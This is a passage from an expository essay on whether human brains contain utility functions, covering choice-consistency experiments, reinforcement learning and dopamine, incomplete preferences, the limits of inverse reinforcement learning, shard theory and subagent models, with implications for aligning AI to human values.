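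Choi and colleagues measured how far they had to shrink a person's budgets before all such contradictions disappeared. Ella's contradiction goes away when we cut her budgets to 80%, so she scores 0.80. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, and an earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made twice as many choices. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, and older people scored lower.

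This is fairly close to consistency, but consistent choices can still be poor ones. Someone who put every point into X, whatever the price, would score a perfect 1 while often paying more for the same chance of winning. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped. Both accounts were equally likely to count, so a sensible person's original and mirrored choices should be consistent when taken together. The average score dropped to 0.733.

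Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, tested all the axioms of expected utility theory together, person by person. For the vast majority of people, violations of independence were small compared with violations of the more basic requirements to rank options consistently and to prefer a lottery that is plainly better. This counts against the popular compromise that people violate independence but faithfully maximise a slightly different function, because nearly every theory of that kind also assumes these basic requirements.

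### When "as if" says nothing

A defender of this view can still fit a utility function to any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We might infer something about her taste in fruit, but we could equally assign a utility of 1 to buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges, and 0 to everything else. The same method works for a man who lies motionless all day. Because it can fit whatever happens, it predicts nothing.

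The trick also removes Allais's contradiction. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing will regret it for years, so we could count this as a different outcome from winning nothing in the second pair, where she never had a sure thing. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 12, $1 million 10, nothing 0, and nothing with regret −50. Then A has an expected utility of 10 and B has 8.9 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 9.6, while C has 1.1 and D has 1.2, so she maximises expected utility by choosing A and D.

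Adding regret to the description of an outcome is reasonable if people really do anticipate regret and care about it, but it is a cheat if we do it only to save the theory. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. His rule suits a theory of how people ought to choose. In a theory about brains, we may separate two outcomes only if we have independent evidence that the person's brain treats them differently. Choices alone can't provide that evidence, so we need to study the brain's mechanisms.

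### What "approximate" allows

Taylor's maximisers have to be approximate because an exact search takes far too long. With 30 options at each step, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible ten-step plans. Even ignoring chance, a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need nearly a week to check them all, and trillions of years to check every twenty-step plan.

One shortcut is to learn how good situations are and store the results. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote down the condition that correct estimates must satisfy:

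V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)].

V(s) is the value of situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In words, the value of a situation is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the situation that action leads to.

An agent that doesn't know the correct values can start with guesses and correct them as it goes. Suppose that a rat in a maze values turning left at a certain junction at 4. It turns left, finds a crumb worth 1, and enters a corridor where its best option has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, turning left now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 6 more than the rat expected. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, its new estimate is

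4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6.

After another identical trip, the estimate is 5.14, and it keeps moving towards 10. The rat never has to plan a route to the end of the maze.

Another shortcut is sampling, in which the agent imagines a few possible futures and averages their utilities. This works badly for rare disasters. If an action has a 1% chance of ruin, ten randomly imagined futures will all leave it out about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A good sampler would imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen, then try to correct for the excess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to research that uses this kind of sampling to explain people's exaggerated fear of vivid, unlikely events. If so, some of the evidence for prospect theory may show how a brain with limited time approximates expected utility.

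The claim that the brain approximately maximises expected utility could fit any behaviour unless we specify what would count against it. If a person's odd choices are errors in pursuing a goal, they should become less common when she has more time, more practice or more at stake. If they don't, she may have a different goal, or none that a utility function describes.

### Signals of value in the brain

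In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. When these rats next had access to the lever, with no pellets coming out, they pressed it less than the others. They must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with being sick, roughly as a planner would. But Adams found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. So an animal can sometimes pursue an outcome and sometimes act from habit.

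Neuroscientists have found signals that resemble the learning rule above. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague brought the evidence together in 1997. When a monkey unexpectedly gets some juice, dopamine-releasing neurons in its midbrain fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead of the juice. If no juice follows the light, their firing drops when the juice was due. These neurons seem to signal reward prediction error (the 6 in the rat's update), which is the difference between the reward an animal gets or can now expect and what it expected before.

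Other neurons seem to track value itself. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally happy with one drop of grape juice or three of apple, we can measure both juices on one scale of value. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, fired in proportion to an offer's value on that scale, whichever side of the screen it was on. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's group showed that electrically stimulating this area could shift monkeys' choices, so the area influences choices as well as reflecting them.

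In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that none of this shows that the brain uses a common currency of value. A neuron that fires more for a better offer may reflect how closely the monkey is attending to the offer, or what it is about to do. Animals can also learn to choose well without storing values. Suppose a monkey gradually becomes more inclined to repeat whatever worked and less inclined to repeat whatever didn't. It will come to pick the better juice, and an experimenter can calculate a "value" for each juice from the monkey's choices, but its brain may contain only inclinations to act.

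This is evidence against a simple model in which the brain looks up two numbers and picks the larger. It is weaker evidence against Taylor's view, which counts agents that only learn which actions tend to work as approximate maximisers. The drawback of including such agents appears in unfamiliar situations. A monkey that represents what it wants can pursue it in a new way, whereas trained inclinations alone may not imply anything about a choice the monkey has never faced.

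Recent work also suggests that dopamine carries more than a single number. Will Dabney and colleagues found in 2020 that some dopamine neurons in mice respond as if predicting a large reward and others as if predicting a small one, so together they can represent a range of possible rewards as well as the average. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Paul Masset and colleagues report that different dopamine neurons also discount future rewards at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task predicts its rate in another. Also in 2025, Margarida Sousa and colleagues used less than half a second of activity in these neurons to decode a map of how large future rewards might be and when they might arrive.

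Different discount rates can favour different choices. Take a choice between 6 units of reward now and 10 units five steps later. With γ = 0.95 the later reward is worth 7.7 now, so waiting is better. With γ = 0.8 it is worth 3.3, so taking the 6 is better. Suppose that an animal's brain averages the two values. The later reward is then worth 5.5, and the animal takes the 6. But if the same choice is offered ten steps in advance, the averages are 2.1 for the smaller reward and 2.5 for the larger one, so the animal plans to wait. When the time comes, it changes its mind and takes the 6. People often abandon planned diets in a similar way. We don't know that brains average in this way, but the example shows that a brain can have many value signals and still lack a stable ranking of outcomes.

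### Reward and utility are different things

Even if dopamine neurons worked exactly like the error term in the rat's update, their activity would not show what a person wants. Reward is a signal that changes behaviour during learning, whereas utility, in the sense that matters to Taylor, measures how much an agent wants an outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that AI researchers use "reward" for both, and for several other things.

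Most fathers would refuse a brain implant that produced the strongest possible reward signal for the rest of their lives if they could never see their children again. Reward may have helped make them love their children, but they now want their children to be well. If we inferred these fathers' values from their reward systems, we would conclude that they should accept the implant.

Ordinary reward functions also handle the past poorly, because they score each moment by the situation at that moment and add up the scores. Paying a neighbour £50 may keep a promise or be an unexplained gift, and the bank balances are the same in both cases. The scores can differ only if the description of the present includes the promise. A utility function can cover whole histories, which avoids this problem but makes the function much harder to learn or compute.

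### Values that resist a single scale

Some philosophers object that a utility function would misdescribe even a calm and well-informed person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. Each option is better in an important way, and there may be no fact about which is better overall. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

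The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued since the 1990s that two careers, such as law and music, can be "on a par". We can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal, since an extra £100 in salary would not make either one the better choice. Chang thinks someone can resolve such a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason. If she is right, an AI that examined the person's brain before the decision would not find a hidden preference for law over music, because the person had not yet formed one.

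Experiments can easily miss such gaps because they require an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data developers use to align AI systems for the same reason, and adds that a forced choice can make a fully rational person look irrational. If the woman with the egg and the album has to choose, she may take the album on Monday and the egg minus a dollar on Tuesday. Forced choices could also explain some of the inconsistency that Choi and colleagues measured, but they hardly explain why people paid extra for an identical chance of winning.

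*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that giving up completeness also makes independence harder to keep. Incomplete preferences are commonly represented by giving a person several utility functions and saying that she prefers one option to another if and only if every function gives it a higher expected utility. Suppose that Priya judges jobs by pay and by interest. A bank job scores 10 for pay and 0 for interest, a theatre job scores 0 and 10, and a school job scores 4 and 4. A coin toss between the bank and the theatre has an average of 5 on both scales, so she prefers the toss to the school. But she doesn't prefer either the bank or the theatre to the school, so she would give up the school job for a coin toss that can't give her anything she prefers to it. The paper suggests keeping incomplete preferences and abandoning independence.

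Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong place to start. On their account, a person first judges her options by separate concepts, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and only then decides. A utility function records at most the result of the weighing. If we know only that someone preferred one essay to another, we can't tell whether she cared about its style or its truthfulness, so we can't predict what she will think of an essay that is stylish but untruthful.

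In a later essay, Taylor raises a doubt of her own, arguing that human brains don't seem to divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values. The rat's 4.6 already mixes the two, since it depends on both how much the rat likes food and where it thinks the food is. In people, language mixes them further. Someone may act differently after reading a moral argument, or may behave much as before but start to describe a former means as an end in itself. Taylor suggests that whatever stays fixed through these changes probably concerns things like eating and social acceptance, in terms that may not fit the world as physics describes it. She concludes that humans may have no identifiable values that an AI could simply adopt.

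The mixing alone does not prove that. A chess program's learned judgement of a position also combines facts about chess with the aim of winning, yet its aim is still to win. We know this because programmers chose the rule that scored its games, but we have no such rule to consult for humans.

### How much Taylor's definition needs

People don't obey the four axioms, but Taylor's definition doesn't require them to. It refers to something as long as some processes in the brain represent possible outcomes as better or worse and move the person towards the better ones. The rats that stopped pressing the lever had such a process, and it would be very surprising if humans, who make long-term plans such as saving for a pension, did not. Habits and trained inclinations also influence behaviour, so this process does not control everything we do.

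Her measure of alignment needs much more, because it requires a human score for whichever world an AI ranks highest, and that world may be unlike anything people have experienced. Suppose someone judges worlds on two scales that can't be combined. A flourishing civilisation (A) scores 10 and 6, a somewhat poorer one (B) scores 8 and 9, and a world with no people left (C) scores 0 on both. We then can't use her measure to decide whether an AI that aims for A is better aligned than one that aims for B, but an AI that aims for C is clearly worse than either. The evidence supports a partial ranking like this in human values, but it gives us little reason to think that the brain already contains a finer ranking, on which an AI could score 8 rather than 10 for a future that no human has imagined.

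## Could a person's utility function be worked out from what they do?

Even if a woman's brain contains a maximiser with a single, complete utility function, an AI built to serve her still has to find out what that function is. The obvious method is to watch what she does and infer the function from that.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it, reversing the usual task of finding behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for an agent that behaves optimally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). "Reward" here means whatever the agent is trying to maximise over time, so it corresponds to utility rather than to a training signal in the brain.

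The method has had practical successes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists use closely related methods to predict reactions to untried policies. One team estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under the country's very high tax on new cars, then used them to calculate the effects of a lower tax, which they could not have predicted by copying past behaviour.

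### Too many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning has a trivial solution in which the person being observed values everything at 0. Any behaviour would then be optimal, because no alternative would earn more. Ng and Russell called this kind of problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. That excludes the zero function, but it is only a rule of thumb, and it could make someone who always drinks tea because they slightly prefer it to coffee appear to prefer it strongly.

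Occasional mistakes give an observer more information. If a person picks tea nine times out of ten, a reward of zero no longer fits, because she would then pick tea only half the time. But the observer still can't tell what she enjoys now from what she expects to enjoy later.

Suppose that Amir can spend a year on a course and then hold a degree, and that he gives rewards a year away a weight of 0.9. If the course is worth 0 to him and the degree 10, enrolling is worth

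0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

If he loves the course, which is worth 9 to him, and cares nothing for the degree, enrolling is worth

9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.

Either way, he turns down a job worth 8 and accepts one worth 10.

We can do the same to any reward function r. Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and replace the reward for taking action a in s with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × expected Φ(s′),

where β is the discount factor and s′ the next situation. For Amir, Φ is −10 when he holds the degree and 0 otherwise. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explains why this never changes behaviour: it raises or lowers the value of every option in a situation by the same amount. For an agent with a standard pattern of random mistakes, it is also the only ambiguity, provided that we know β and how actions lead to new situations.

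The difference matters when circumstances change. If the university stopped awarding degrees, whether Amir stayed or left would show whether he loves the course or wants the degree. Watching people in enough different circumstances would therefore help us work out what they value, if they always chose well.

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every situation instead. In a classic model of when to replace bus engines, the fixed reward was based on the cost of a new engine. People's lives seldom offer such a fixed point. If we declare that a graduate who sits at home gets a reward of 0, we will calculate that Amir loves studying, even if he hates every lecture. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a rule as a way to pick one representative from all the rewards that fit the behaviour. The reward picked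 this way need not be the true one.

A person's behaviour also doesn't settle how much they value things that never happen. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, we can change the rewards for events that never occur without changing the agent's behaviour. Taylor's measure of alignment depends on such rewards because it scores worlds that nobody has lived in.

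For some purposes, an AI doesn't need to recover a person's exact utility function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can do nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering that standard. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise looks for a reward that leads players to respond to each other in roughly the same way as the exact one would. These methods are enough for an AI that drives as a good driver would, but not for one that has to decide whether Amir would like a degree without the course.

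### Trading beliefs against values

So far the observer has known what the person believes. Taylor points out in a later essay that an observer who doesn't know this can explain the same choices by different combinations of beliefs and values.

Suppose Rosa thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Taking an umbrella gives her a utility of 6 in rain and 4 in sun, and going without gives her 0 and 8. She takes the umbrella because its expected utility is 5, against 4 for going without. If she thought rain was twice as likely as sun, and her utilities in rain were halved, she would still take the umbrella, because the expected utilities would be 10/3 and 8/3.

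| | Chance of rain | Utility in rain | Utility in sun | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, first description | 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| No umbrella, first description | 1/2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Umbrella, second description | 2/3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| No umbrella, second description | 2/3 | 0 | 8 | 2.67 |

Both expected utilities have shrunk by a third, so Rosa still takes the umbrella. This works for any choice, because multiplying the probability of rain by some number and dividing all the utilities in rain by the same number leaves their products unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 then multiplies every option's expected utility by the same factor. Taylor adds that we could even give everyone the same utility function and attribute all their differences to beliefs.

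Offering Rosa a bet doesn't show which description is right. Suppose she is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it's sunny. On the first description, this is because she thinks rain and sun are equally likely. On the second, she thinks rain is twice as likely, but £10 is worth half as much to her on a rainy day. Showing her a weather forecast doesn't help either, because it changes her odds by the same factor in both descriptions.

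An AI that chooses for Rosa does need to know which description is right. If the AI knows the real chance of rain is 50%, the first set of utilities favours the umbrella by 5 to 4. The second favours leaving it at home by 4 to 3.5, and implies that Rosa carries an umbrella only because she is too pessimistic about the weather.

We can separate the two descriptions by assuming that £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, or that her beliefs match the real frequencies. The second assumption is reasonable for rain in a town where she has lived for years, but much less so for the safety of a new medicine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that a person gathers information only when it is worth the effort. The method tests whether someone's choices fit this description. If they do, it returns a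 set of possible answers for the person's utilities and the effort that paying attention takes.

### Planners and rewards

People also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone if he doesn't know how rational she is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her skills and biases. They make the observer's task easier by assuming he already knows what she would do in every situation.

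Take Omar, who goes running every morning and always refuses dessert. Each of these pairs fits his behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What an AI maximising that reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | +1 for running and refusing dessert | Helps him run |
| Picks the worst action | −1 for running and refusing dessert | Stops him from running |
| Runs and refuses dessert whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

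Every reward function fits Omar's behaviour, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores the reward function and does what Omar does. Watching him for longer can't narrow them down, since the observer already knows everything he would do.

An AI also cannot choose a plan that is safe under every reward function that fits Omar's behaviour. Suppose that, under some reward function R, the best available plan scores 10, the worst scores −10, and the AI's choice scores 4. Its choice falls short of the best by 6. But if −R is the true reward function, the same choice scores −4 and the best plan scores 10, a shortfall of 14. The two shortfalls add up to 20 for any plan, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits Omar's behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

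Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Omar's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit him also reproduce his behaviour, so together they can't be much shorter. But "ignore the reward and run this program" is only a few bits longer than a million. The absurd descriptions are therefore about as simple as any description that fits him can be.

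They suspect that the sensible description is much longer, because it also has to specify which of Omar's choices are mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. Most of us call that a bias, but we don't call it a bias when someone pays more for better chocolate. A record of what people paid doesn't show which of these is a bias.

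A critic replied that the same argument would make physics impossible. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could always write down a "law" that lists everything that happens. Also, if Omar's brain does contain a planner and a reward, the shortest program that reproduces his behaviour may consist of those two parts, even if that program is long.

The critic is right that Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown the sensible description to be longer, and they present this step as a conjecture. But their argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it, because "seek what is worth +3" and "avoid what is worth −3" are equally long. In physics, two minus signs that cancel are harmless because the predictions stay the same. But an AI that serves Omar takes the reward and discards the planner, so it keeps the reward's minus sign without the planner's minus sign to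 cancel it.

To rule out this reversal, we need only assume that people get what they want more often than they would by trying to avoid it, which hardly anyone would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting well and can't come from observation alone. Excluding the most absurd descriptions takes very little information. It is harder to choose among the many that remain, for example, to tell whether Omar dislikes dessert or loves it and is afraid of getting fat.

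### Building in people's mistakes

Taylor suggests that finding the values of maximisers in the brain would require something like inverse planning, a method from cognitive science. The observer assumes that a person plans fairly well. The observer then works out what she would do for each goal she might have, and uses probability theory to infer her goal from her actions.

For example, a woman leaves her flat, and we think she is equally likely to want the café or the library. Someone going to the café would turn left 90% of the time, and someone going to the library 20% of the time. She turns left. The probability that she wants the café is now

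(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If we had assumed that she usually goes the wrong way, with chances of 10% and 80%, the same left turn would have lowered it to 11%. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how accurately it models her planning.

The noisy-choice model from the common-ratio example works well for many data sets but handles systematic mistakes badly. Suppose a man books a Tuesday gym session on nine Sundays out of ten but goes on only two Tuesdays out of ten. He chooses the gym in 55% of his choices overall, so a model that ignores when he chooses would imply that he hardly cares either way.

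Armstrong and Mindermann describe several attempts to do better. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built models to infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving immediate rewards too much weight. Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan added the errors that come from breaking a plan into smaller plans. Andreas Hula and colleagues modelled players in simple economic games who estimate how impulsive their opponents are and how far ahead those opponents plan.

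Such a model can detect that the man at the gym treats the present differently from the future. But the data don't show whether he makes his mistake on Sunday, when he forgets how tired he will be, or on Tuesday, when he gives in and stays on the sofa. The designer decides that by choosing which of the two to call a bias.

Other researchers have tried to learn the biases from data. One team started with a flexible planner that behaved almost rationally, then adjusted it to fit an agent with systematic faults. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. The method avoids the absurd solutions because it starts close to rationality, so the starting point serves as a normative assumption.

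If many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts, we could work out which shortcuts a brain with limited time would take and infer people's goals from them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that this approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

### Learning from many people's judgements

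People can understand each other without this mathematics. When a man walks into a glass door, everyone concludes that he didn't see it, not that he wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people's judgements about each other often agree, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

An AI could therefore learn those assumptions from people's judgements, as one of Taylor's commenters proposed. The commenter argued that the best way to find something we can't specify is often to train a model on a broader task that requires it, and then narrow the model down. A system that predicts human behaviour well must already represent what people want. Language models have made this more plausible, because they have learned a great deal about how people interpret each other without anyone writing down the rules.

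Taylor objected that behaviour provides no "ground truth" for checking the result. The commenter answered that people can often just tell what others value, and gave children as an example. Taylor thinks that even children mostly learn what they are supposed to say about values, while what they aim for is partly built in.

Taylor's objection seems too strong for easy cases. Pain is a state of mind too, yet doctors can usually tell whether a patient is in pain from what she says, how she moves and whether painkillers help. We can also test the claim that the man didn't see the door. If we put a sticker on the glass and he then walks round the door, he probably didn't want to hit it.

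Her objection is much more convincing where people's judgements disagree or share a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries in 1974, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions in a survey can also change what people say about their own values. Collecting more judgements removes random errors but not shared ones. If 10,000 judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, the majority is almost certainly right. But if they all believe that Omar hates dessert because he always says so, asking all 10,000 gives no more evidence than asking one.

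### What brain data could add

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, but two brain mechanisms that produce the same behaviour can still differ inside.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he holds that pair. She calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could see at once which she wanted by reading her code. The version that wants the money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The version that wants to lose would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

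This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and neurons aren't labelled. The neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would only if we could also translate the brain's state into beliefs, preferences and biases.

Experiments might provide part of that translation. Researchers could show Rosa bags of coloured balls in known proportions, ask her to guess which colour will come out, and look for brain activity that tracks how likely she thinks each colour is. If the same activity indicated a probability of 1/2 when she thought about rain, they would have reason to prefer the first description of her values to the second. This assumes that the activity means the same thing for weather as for coloured balls, which they could test on many other subjects.

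However, brain data may not be enough to settle which parts of a person an AI should serve. The critic who defended simplicity expects the best explanation of someone's behaviour to have many components rather than one planner and one reward. Researchers would then have to argue about which components are goals the AI should respect and which are limitations it should help the person overcome. The man who books the gym on Sunday and stays at home on Tuesday may have one goal and a weakness, or two goals that each prevail at different times.

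## Does a person have one utility function or several competing values?

A man who books a gym session on Sunday and skips it on Tuesday may be pursuing one goal badly or two goals in turn. Taylor allows for both possibilities. In the first, the brain has a single utility function, which may combine several scores, such as those for food, company and safety. She suggests that the combination is monotonic, so a rise in one score never lowers the total if the others stay the same. In the second, the brain contains several maximisers, each with its own utility function, and the person's behaviour depends on how the maximisers interact.

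Taylor is right that her main argument doesn't depend on whether a person has one utility function or several competing values. If evolution gave people values that other minds would not develop, an unaligned AI would lack them either way.

The difference matters when someone tries to build an aligned AI. If a person has one utility function, Taylor's alignment score is a single number, but if she has five competing values, it is five numbers until somebody decides how to combine them. The AI also has to distinguish between a person changing her mind by mistake and acting on a different value. And if it learns only nine of her ten values, the damage from missing the tenth depends on how the ten combine.

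### Shard theory

For the view that a person has several competing values, Taylor refers readers to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. They describe human values as "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in situations similar to those where earlier rewards strengthened them. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, presents the theory as an attempt to learn about AI from the similarities between its training and human learning within a lifetime.

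Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain.

1. The cortex, the large outer part of the brain, starts life with roughly random local connections, so genes don't write particular values into it. Whether this is true is a question about evolution and heredity, and a contested one.
2. The brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and in doing so builds a model of the world.
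3. The brain also learns by reinforcement. Simple inborn circuits respond to things like sugar on the tongue, and the brain then strengthens whatever processes have just been active.

In shard theory's main example, a baby flails and happens to get juice from a pouch into his mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the processes that were active just before, including the ones that recognised the pouch and moved his arm. The next time he sees a pouch, he is more likely to reach for it. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview, suggests that the brain might strengthen everything that became active in the last thirty seconds. That would also strengthen pointless twitches, but they would soon fade because twitching doesn't reliably lead to sugar.

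As the baby's world model improves, he learns that a juice pouch still exists when it is behind him, so he turns round to get it. Later he can imagine crawling to the kitchen and finding juice there. Each success strengthens the processes that led to it, and the initial reflex becomes a shard that influences his plans.

Pope and Turner use "bidding" as a metaphor for this influence. When the juice shard is active, it makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that he expects to end in juice. It does this in ways that have worked before, such as bringing back a memory of where he last saw a pouch. If he also has a shard for being near adults, the two shards may make different plans more likely, and he may crawl towards his father, stop, and turn back to the juice.

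Social values could form in the same way. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, gives an example in its summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Someone gets a reward when a friend smiles, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke.

According to the theory, the baby doesn't come to want reward itself, because his brain strengthened thoughts about juice and he had no concept of a reward signal. By the time he learns about reward, he already cares about other things. Udell uses this to explain why most people avoid heroin even when they know how rewarding it is. They can foresee that taking it would strengthen a craving and that their other values would suffer. Similarly, a student may turn down a well-paid law career because she expects it to make her more selfish.

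Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, summarised the theory in nine theses and raised doubts about all of them. He agrees that trained agents don't always pursue reward, but he thinks advanced AI may come to do so anyway. Juice nearly always accompanies reward in a nursery, but few things accompany it across thousands of different training tasks, so training would favour an AI that aims for reward directly.

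Chan also points out that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding the shards in a brain or network. Without these, a defender of the theory can explain any change of mind by adding another shard, much as we can fit a utility function to any behaviour by redescribing the outcomes.

### One function or two for a man outside a bar

Suppose two shards influence what Tom does after work, one concerned with drinking and the other with health. Going to the bar scores 10 for drinking and 2 for health. Going home scores 0 and 8. At his desk, Tom gives the drinking score a weight of 0.2 and the health score 0.8. Outside the bar, where he can hear the music, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

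| | Bar | Home |
|---|---|---|
| At his desk | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |
| Outside the bar | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |

Tom prefers home when he is at his desk and the bar when he is outside it. No fixed utility function over "bar" and "home" fits both preferences. He may also take a longer route home to avoid the music. According to Udell, some people alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars because their other shards keep the drinking shard inactive by keeping them away from its triggers.

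We can still describe Tom with one utility function if we make the context part of the outcome. For example, going home by the quiet route could have a utility of 4, drinking after hearing the music 2, and going home after hearing it 1. He then takes the quiet route if he can, and drinks if he can't.

Both descriptions fit everything Tom does, but they imply different ways to help him. Suppose roadworks close the quiet route and he has to walk past the bar. Under the single function, he is better off drinking, because drinking has the higher utility (2 rather than 1). Under the two-shard description, the answer depends on which weights the AI uses. If it uses the weights he has at his desk, it should help him get home. An AI that serves Tom therefore has to decide whether he has one function or several.

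### Committees with vetoes

Tom acts on different values at different times. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a mind made up of subagents, each with its own utility function and the ability to block a decision. The mind accepts a change only if it leaves no subagent worse off.

For example, suppose one member of a committee cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza and the other cares only about mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, but it will swap either for a pizza with both toppings. It has a gap in its preferences, like the woman who couldn't rank the Fabergé egg against her wedding album.

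Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences don't run in a circle. Committees can also represent choices that depend on the past, and his main example is a financial market. Prices may be the same on two days, but if different traders hold the money, the market as a whole makes different choices. He expects a complete scan of a human brain to reveal several optimisers negotiating with one another rather than a single optimiser.

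The mathematics doesn't support that prediction by itself, because it shows only that we can describe certain choices as if a committee made them. A reader also objected that people with poor self-control look less like a unanimous committee than like a tug-of-war. Outside the bar, for example, Tom's concern for his health doesn't block anything.

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees, after Soares persuaded him that the members could do better by making a deal. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) gives an example in which John and David have to share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows.

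| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that on half of their evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep the pizzas they have, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If both men give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. They now behave as if they had a single ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. When the offers are less evenly balanced, they can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up, so that both still gain.

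In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the committee vetoes any swap that some member dislikes and looks only at the current offer. The policy he proposed for the woman with the egg lets an agent avoid bad trades while keeping its preferences incomplete.

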